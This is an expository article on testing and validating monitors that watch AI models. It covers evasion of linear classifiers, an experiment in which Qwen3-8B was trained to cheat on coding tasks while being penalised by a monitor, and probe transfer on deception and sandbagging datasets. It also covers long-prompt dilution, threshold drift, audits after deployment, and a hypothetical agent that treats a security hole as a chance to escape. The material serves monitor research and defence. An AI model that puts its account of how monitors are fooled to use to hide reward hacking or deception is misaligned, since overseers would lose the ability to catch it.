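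The remedy requires many simulated attacks, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a shortcut. Earlier work had proposed checking how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weight over its features. Across 200 classifiers, this evenness had almost no correlation with the measured difficulty of evasion. One possible reason is that evenness doesn't account for the number of features. In the cue-counting example, the three-cue and ten-cue monitors both spread their weight perfectly evenly, but the ten-cue monitor takes almost three times as many changes to evade.

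S is also estimated from limited data under assumed costs, so a search that maximises S can overfit the estimate. The chosen monitor may be hard to evade only for the opponent simulated in the search. The developer can check this by measuring how hard the final monitor is to evade on new examples, with a different simulation.

Another option, which doesn't change the search, is to combine several classifiers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes earlier work in which a system labelled an example "uncertain", instead of giving its usual verdict, when its classifiers disagreed. This helps only if a change that evades one classifier doesn't also evade the others.

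### When more features don't help

A broad monitor is harder to evade, but opponents may still manage it. In Zhang and colleagues' spam experiment, an attacker who could make up to 20 changes evaded the filter almost every time. Allagan and colleagues' classifiers used 30 features and still failed after one or two easy changes.

Extra features don't make a monitor harder to evade if one change removes several at once. If a single change removed all ten cues, the ten-cue monitor would be easier to evade than one with three cues that had to be removed separately. Some models of strategic behaviour allow for this. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), changing one feature can affect how hard it is to change another.

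Other researchers have argued that feature selection makes classifiers harder to attack. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) proposes it as a defence and compares classifiers by the average distortion needed to fool them. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tested four standard ways of reducing the number of features. For support vector machines, all four reduced the accuracy lost to every attack tested. For decision trees and random forests, the results depended on the method and the attack.

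Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker can do. Two of Meymani and Razavi-Far's three attacks corrupted the training data, which is not evasion. The third added the same number to every feature, so dropping a feature also removed one of the attack's changes. Li and Vorobeychik's adversary was penalized for each change separately, which favors monitors that take many changes to evade. Meymani and Razavi-Far also measure robustness by how far performance falls under attack, and a classifier that performs worse before the attack can have less room to fall.

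The cue-counting example gives a similar result if all cues become rarer together. When each cue appears in 60% of harmful outputs instead of 90%, the ten-cue monitor catches 83% of them and the three-cue monitor catches 65%. At 30%, they catch 15% and 22%, so the three-cue monitor is better. A broad monitor is useful against an opponent who has to spend effort on each change, but it may not help against a general change in how harmful outputs look.

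An opponent also has to know which cues the monitor uses. Suppose a harmful output has all ten cues and the opponent removes two at random. This gets past the three-cue monitor only 6.7% of the time, because both must be among the three cues it uses. Removing six at random succeeds two times in three, whereas removing any six defeats the ten-cue monitor. The small monitor is therefore much easier for an informed opponent to evade, but not always for an uninformed one.

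Keeping the monitor secret helps, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust defence, since details can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who couldn't see the filter but knew its features and had 500 similar emails to train a substitute. The attacker needed more changes than with full knowledge, but could still evade the filter. A model trained with a monitor's score in its reward can learn to evade the monitor without information about how it works, because the reward favours responses with lower scores.

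### Training against one monitor and testing the others

A developer who trains a model against one monitor may keep others out of training and use them to check the result. These held-out monitors are useful only if training doesn't weaken them too. Experiments published online in July 2026 tested whether it does.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on coding problems that it could pass by writing in the expected answer instead of solving them. The model earned a reward for passing, minus a penalty proportional to one monitor's suspicion score, which ranged from 0 to 1. In many runs the penalty had a weight of 1, so lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.4 increased the average reward as much as raising the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The model could therefore earn more by writing less suspicious responses, even if they passed somewhat less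 often.

The study compared six monitors. Four were prompted language models, using either a weaker or a stronger model and reading either the final output alone or the output together with the monitored model's reasoning. The other two were probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so any loss of performance came from changes in the text, not changes inside the trained model.

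The researchers measured evasion by the fall in average suspicion of the cheating responses. They measured degradation by d′ (d-prime), the number of standard deviations between the average scores of cheating and honest responses. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 0 is guessing, 1.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, and 3.75 to 0.996.

Training against the weaker prompted monitor often produced cheating that looked less suspicious to it and to a version of that monitor that read different text. The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. It had also scored higher on example cheating before the training, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.90 for the weaker one. This counts against a general rule that high-scoring monitors are easy to evade. But the two monitors used different language models, whereas a search over many similar probes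 may find one that scores high by luck or by relying on a few superficial features.

Most monitors lost a little d′ even in runs with no penalty, probably because the model's responses changed as it learned to cheat. With this loss subtracted, training against a probe weakened all the prompted monitors, perhaps more than it weakened the other probe. Training against the weaker prompted monitors weakened the probes, while training against the stronger ones made most other monitors better at telling cheating from honest code.

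In one run against a weaker monitor, the held-out stronger monitor that read the model's reasoning became worse at separating cheating from honest responses, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. It was no easier to evade, because it still rated cheating as suspicious, but it had started to rate honest responses as suspicious too. The probes lost all ability to separate the two groups for the same reason.

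Across the experiments, the suspicion scores of different monitors tended to fall together more than their d′ did. If this pattern holds, a developer could often restore a held-out monitor by setting a new threshold after training, as in the example where every score halved. Finding the new threshold requires new labelled examples from the trained model, since the old ones would give the old threshold.

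The evidence is preliminary. The researchers used one starting model and one coding environment, with a few dozen training runs and wide error bars on many comparisons. They say they couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the prompted monitors, or whether training against a prompted monitor would help or harm the probes. The stronger monitors were rarely fooled, so estimates of what would happen if they were fooled are extrapolated from small changes.

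The monitors that got worse tended to do so gradually, so a developer who checks the held-out monitors a few times during training could notice the decline and stop. But using the results to decide what to do next is adaptive reuse of the held-out monitors. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until those monitors look good is selecting against them too.

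## How to test a monitor on data unlike its validation set

New examples from the same collection can't expose a shortcut, so a developer also has to test a monitor on data collected in a different way or for a different purpose. Before deployment, this mostly means deciding which labelled data to keep out of training, the search and the choice of threshold.

### Leaving out whole sources

A random split puts rows from every source into both the training and the test data, so a monitor can score well by recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect for probes that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for these the source determines the label. A linear classifier trained on the same activations as the probes identified the correct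 dataset 89% of the time.

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains the monitor on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. For a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on the test splits that some datasets provide, but 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. On three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

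The drop varied widely between datasets. On Llama, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also depended on the monitored model. In one dataset of attacks on AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% when applied to Llama's activations and none when applied to those of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Average performance across datasets is therefore a poor guide to performance on any particular new one.

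The probes may order prompts better than the 0.912 suggests. That figure comes from ranking the scores of 17 separately trained probes in a single list (Fomin merged two of the datasets), and a probe whose scores all run high or low distorts this list even if it orders its own dataset well. Each probe was also trained without a dataset that the final monitor would be trained on. But Fomin notes that the test is too lenient if several datasets were collected the same way.

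Leaving a source out of training doesn't stop a monitor from learning a shortcut. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Fomin, 2026) explains this for probes that judge the language level of learners' writing. Exam topics tend to vary with language level, so a probe can use the topic in place of language ability. Holding out a whole collection only lowers the test score of such a probe. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but the best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

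### Keeping some distributions out of the search

Leave-one-out testing uses every dataset for both training and testing, in different rounds. Kramár and colleagues instead gave each kind of prompt a fixed role when they built their probes for cyberattack requests.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
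| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks in very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column. The validation column contains only two kinds of prompt, and only these are used to choose each probe's seed and threshold. Four other kinds appear only in the test column, so neither training nor the search could adapt to them, except that AlphaEvolve used some very long prompts.

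An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over tokens, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts. It raised no false alarms on ordinary very long prompts, so its alarms in use would not have revealed the problem.

Dilution probably explains the misses. The ordinary very long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. If the probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the harmful tokens get 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 6% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the ordinary tokens largely determine the score.

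A probe that takes the highest token score avoids dilution, but each extra harmless token adds a chance of a false alarm. One such probe caught all the attacks in very long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues eventually preferred a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary very long prompts, even though its training data contained no very long prompts.

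Training the attention probe on very long prompts also worked. Its miss rate on them fell to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. A developer who does this needs to test the probe on some other unfamiliar kind of prompt, because very long prompts are now in its training data.

Separating distributions also requires checking where each example came from. Kramár and colleagues made 2,147 very long attack prompts by adding code to short requests. They excluded 1,711 of them because the same requests appeared in the short training data, which left 436. A check for identical prompts would have missed this overlap, because the added code made every long prompt different from its short version. The reported miss rates are consistent with a final test set of 231 prompts, which would give the 87.9% a standard error of about 2 points.

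### Training on each dataset and testing on the others

A developer with several labelled datasets can train one monitor on each and test every monitor on all of them. The scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal cells give each monitor's score on held-out examples from its own training dataset, and the other cells show how well it transfers to the other datasets.

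A researcher published a test of this kind online in August 2026, using three deception datasets from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The datasets contain 287 role-playing dialogues, 171 dialogues about insider trading and 932 about sandbagging. The researcher trained linear probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, always at the same relative depth, and so did not search over layers.

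Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 for each model. Across datasets, the average over 30 combinations of model, training data and test data was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging usually ranked deceptive replies below honest ones on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 and standard errors of at most 0.016. The other 25 results average about 0.52, so most probes transferred poorly even without these five.

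Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the scores needed reversing. It is unclear why the scores were backwards. The probes may have learned something about format, since the role-playing data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which also suggests a shortcut.

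The test used only small models, which processed replies written by Llama 3.3 70B. It didn't include the 70B model itself, so it doesn't contradict Apollo Research's own results, in which probes on that model had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The role-playing data also contain only 84 honest dialogues. With a single random split, one model's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed, so the researcher used five-fold cross-validation in the final version.

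In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours, and the deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter changed. In the five-model test, the training and test texts were both off-policy, meaning that the monitored model didn't write them, so a switch from off-policy text to the model's own output can't explain the drop. A deployed monitor does read the model's own output, so a probe trained on off-policy text could lose more AUROC in deployment.

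### When outside data become validation data

If a developer scores several monitors on an unfamiliar dataset and keeps the best one, that dataset becomes validation data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to tell test situations from real use, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. It picked the best layer for each training dataset by AUROC on one other dataset, then validated the six winners further. The further validation was necessary because each winner's score on the selection dataset was the highest of 80.

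*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing a classifier's settings when the test images come from an unfamiliar domain, such as drawings instead of photographs. The study used seven image datasets and tried 20 random settings for each training method and test domain. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary training in the unfamiliar domain.

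| Data used to choose the settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from all the training domains | 67.0% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% |
| Held-out examples from the test domain | 68.9% |

The last row is an oracle choice, made using results from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they allowed only 20 evaluations there. They scored the winner on examples that weren't used to choose it, so the 1.9-point gain comes mainly from information about the test domain rather than luck with particular examples.

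About four-fifths of the 3.2-point deficit in the middle row comes from one artificial collection, in which the correct label for an image depends on the domain. The average deficit on the other six collections is 0.8 points, so the low figure is weaker evidence against choosing by left-out domains than it seems. Choosing this way works only if the test domain resembles the left-out domains as much as they resemble each other. For monitors, ordinary cross-validation may be worse, because Fomin's probes all scored between 0.996 and 0.999 on it, and differences that small are little help in choosing among them.

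The number of distributions in the test matters more than the number of examples, so a large test set can give false confidence. Suppose each monitor's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.08 across unfamiliar datasets, independently of the other monitors. Its average over four datasets then has a standard error of 0.04, and the best-scoring of 50 equally good monitors will appear about 0.09 better than it is. More examples from the same four datasets would not reduce this overestimate.

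A developer who uses unfamiliar datasets to choose a monitor needs a second group of unfamiliar datasets for the final test. Researchers don't always keep the two groups separate. Fomin chose the layer for each model by its leave-one-out accuracy, though this probably had little effect, since two late layers of Llama scored 82.3% and 81.8%. Kramár and colleagues picked their preferred probe after seeing the test results, but they passed over one with a lower test error because its error bars were wider.

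### Average, worst-case and weighted scores

A developer who has scores on several distributions needs a rule for combining the scores. The table shows three rules applied to four of the probes for cyberattack requests, using the nine error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for each probe. The last column is their own weighted error.

| Probe | Average of nine error rates | Highest error rate | Weighted error |
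|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 21.5% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Linear probe with a running average | 15.8% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Preferred probe, averaging ten tokens at a time | 11.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Final probe from AlphaEvolve | 11.0% | 32.1% | 2.5% |

The running-average probe has a lower plain average error and a lower maximum error rate than the attention probe, but a higher weighted error. It flags 13.6% of ordinary very long prompts, which would make it unusable on a busy service. A plain average gives this the same weight as missing 13.6% of one kind of attack.

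Weights can also hide a complete failure. The earlier weights counted a missed attack a fifth as much as the final ones did. They penalized missing every attack in one test set no more heavily than two extra percentage points of false alarms on one set of ordinary prompts. An attention probe that missed 92% of the attacks in very long prompts tied for third place under the earlier weights and came ninth under the final ones.

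Choosing by the worst distribution prevents this. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites earlier work in which choosing by average accuracy led to much worse results than choosing by the worst group. But the developer has to know the groups in advance, and the worst score is noisy. If a monitor truly catches 90% of unwanted outputs in each of ten sources, and each source has 50 examples, its lowest score will be about 83.5% on average. A small source can also determine which monitor is chosen. The error rates on harmless multi-turn security conversations are consistent with a test set of 61, so a single conversation changes the rate by 1.6 points.

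Another option is to set a maximum error rate for each distribution and use weights to choose among the monitors that meet all the limits. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false positives but found the results confusing, because a tiny change near a limit could make the score jump. Limits are easier to use for rejecting monitors than for guiding a search.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

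New data can leave AUROC unchanged but make the old threshold useless, as halving every score did in the earlier example. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless outputs. The table shows what happens if scores change in use but AUROC doesn't.

| Change in use | AUROC | Harmful caught at the old threshold | Harmless flagged at the old threshold | Harmful caught after resetting to 1% false alarms |
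|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 88% | 1% | 88% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.993 | 57% | 0.04% | 88% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.993 | 98.5% | 9.2% | 88% |
| Harmless scores twice as spread out, harmful mean 5.53 | 0.993 | 99.9% | 12.2% | 81% |

Recalibration, or choosing a new threshold on new data, fully corrects a shift that moves all scores equally. In the last row, recalibration restores the false positive rate, but the monitor catches fewer harmful outputs because more harmless ones have very high scores.

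In Fomin's results, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 ranged from 0.4% to 17.4% across the five harmless datasets when each was left out of training. The highest rate was on company emails. A single threshold would therefore produce very different false alarm rates on different kinds of traffic.

Even ordinary typing errors can reduce a monitor's performance in a way that recalibration doesn't repair. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three typing errors per message to the test data for a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC hardly reflects this second drop because false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the area it measures. The errors moved malicious prompts below the threshold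 more often than they moved harmless prompts above it, so no new threshold could restore the old performance.

A developer should also be careful about choosing a monitor based on a single such test. When the errors were few and near the end of the message, a probe that passes every token through a small neural network and averages the results lost 0.3 points, while the single-token probe lost 12.0. With an error in every second word, the averaging probe lost 16.8 points and the single-token probe lost 6.9.

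### Checks after deployment

Live traffic is the data the monitor runs on in use, but it is unlabeled. Since nearly all of it is usually harmless, a developer can still set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 0.1% of outputs. To get within 20% of that rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 96 outputs above the threshold, which takes a sample of about 96,000.

A drift test compares recent scores with older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million scores in each sample, it detects gaps above about 0.0019. If the share of outputs above the alarm threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the gap at the threshold is only 0.001, so the test could miss a doubling of the alarms. Counting the alarms would reveal the change. The count would rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and its standard deviation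 is about 32.

Neither check would show that the monitor had stopped catching unwanted outputs. Suppose ten outputs in a million are unwanted, and the monitor goes from catching all of them to catching none. Alarms per million outputs would fall from 1,000 to 990, which is well within ordinary variation.

People can look for misses by auditing outputs that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 10,000 at random and find nothing wrong, the true rate of misses could still be 0.03%, or 300 in a million. In the example with ten unwanted outputs in a million, about nine in ten such audits would find nothing even if the monitor missed all ten.

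Reading outputs just below the threshold is more efficient. If reviewers read a random tenth of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and find four misses, they can estimate that this group contains 40. But a monitor that relies on a shortcut may give very low scores to unwanted outputs that lack it. Reviewers are more likely to find these if they also read outputs that a different kind of monitor flags.

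The developer can also plant known examples of unwanted behaviour in the monitor's input and count how many it flags. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 one month and 70 of 100 new ones the next, the drop is more than three standard errors. Planted examples also test the rest of the system, including whether an alarm reaches a reviewer. They cover only the kinds of behaviour the developer thought of. If the developer adjusts the monitor until it catches them, they become validation data.

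### When people disagree about the label

All these tests require someone to decide which outputs are unwanted. Testers can often check whether an action was harmful. For example, if an agent in a simulation copies a secret file to a public folder, they can look for the file there afterwards. To identify intentional misalignment, where an agent knowingly acts against its instructions or its developer's rules, they also need to know what led to the action.

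Suppose an agent leaves a security hole by using a database function that doesn't check its input for harmful commands. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the hole is a chance to escape, most people would label the transcript misaligned. Without that reasoning, the same code could be an honest mistake.

A red team (people who play the attacker) can test a monitor for harmful actions by searching for actions that succeed without raising an alarm. Each one is a clear failure of the monitor. A monitor for intentional misalignment is harder to test this way, because changes that make the monitor less likely to flag a transcript also make the transcript's correct label less certain. The search therefore tends to produce ambiguous cases.

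In 2025, researchers built a prototype monitor for intentional misalignment by prompting Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold so that it flagged three of about 3,000 transcripts meant to resemble ordinary use. Because that count is so small, the true flag rate on similar data could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%. At this threshold, the monitor caught between 0% and 85% of the misaligned transcripts in different test sets, most of them synthetic.

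The monitor caught only 7% of real cases in which agents had cheated on coding and research tasks. A low figure was almost inevitable at that threshold, because the monitor flagged only three of the 3,000 transcripts, which included 26 known cases of such cheating.

With a lower threshold, the monitor flagged about 1% of the transcripts, and the researchers reviewed 25 of them. They judged six to be misaligned, five to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous. The share of correct alarms is 24% if none of the ambiguous cases count as misaligned and 80% if all of them do. Reviewing more transcripts would reduce sampling error but would not narrow this range.

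The researchers suggest using only cases that ten experts unanimously call misaligned. This would give cleaner labels but leave out the cases where the monitor most needs testing. A reader of their work proposed testing the agent instead of labelling a single transcript. In the database example, a tester could change which of several functions is unsafe and see whether the agent keeps choosing the unsafe one. If it did, that would be much better evidence of intent, but it would describe the agent's general behaviour, and a monitor has to score each transcript separately.
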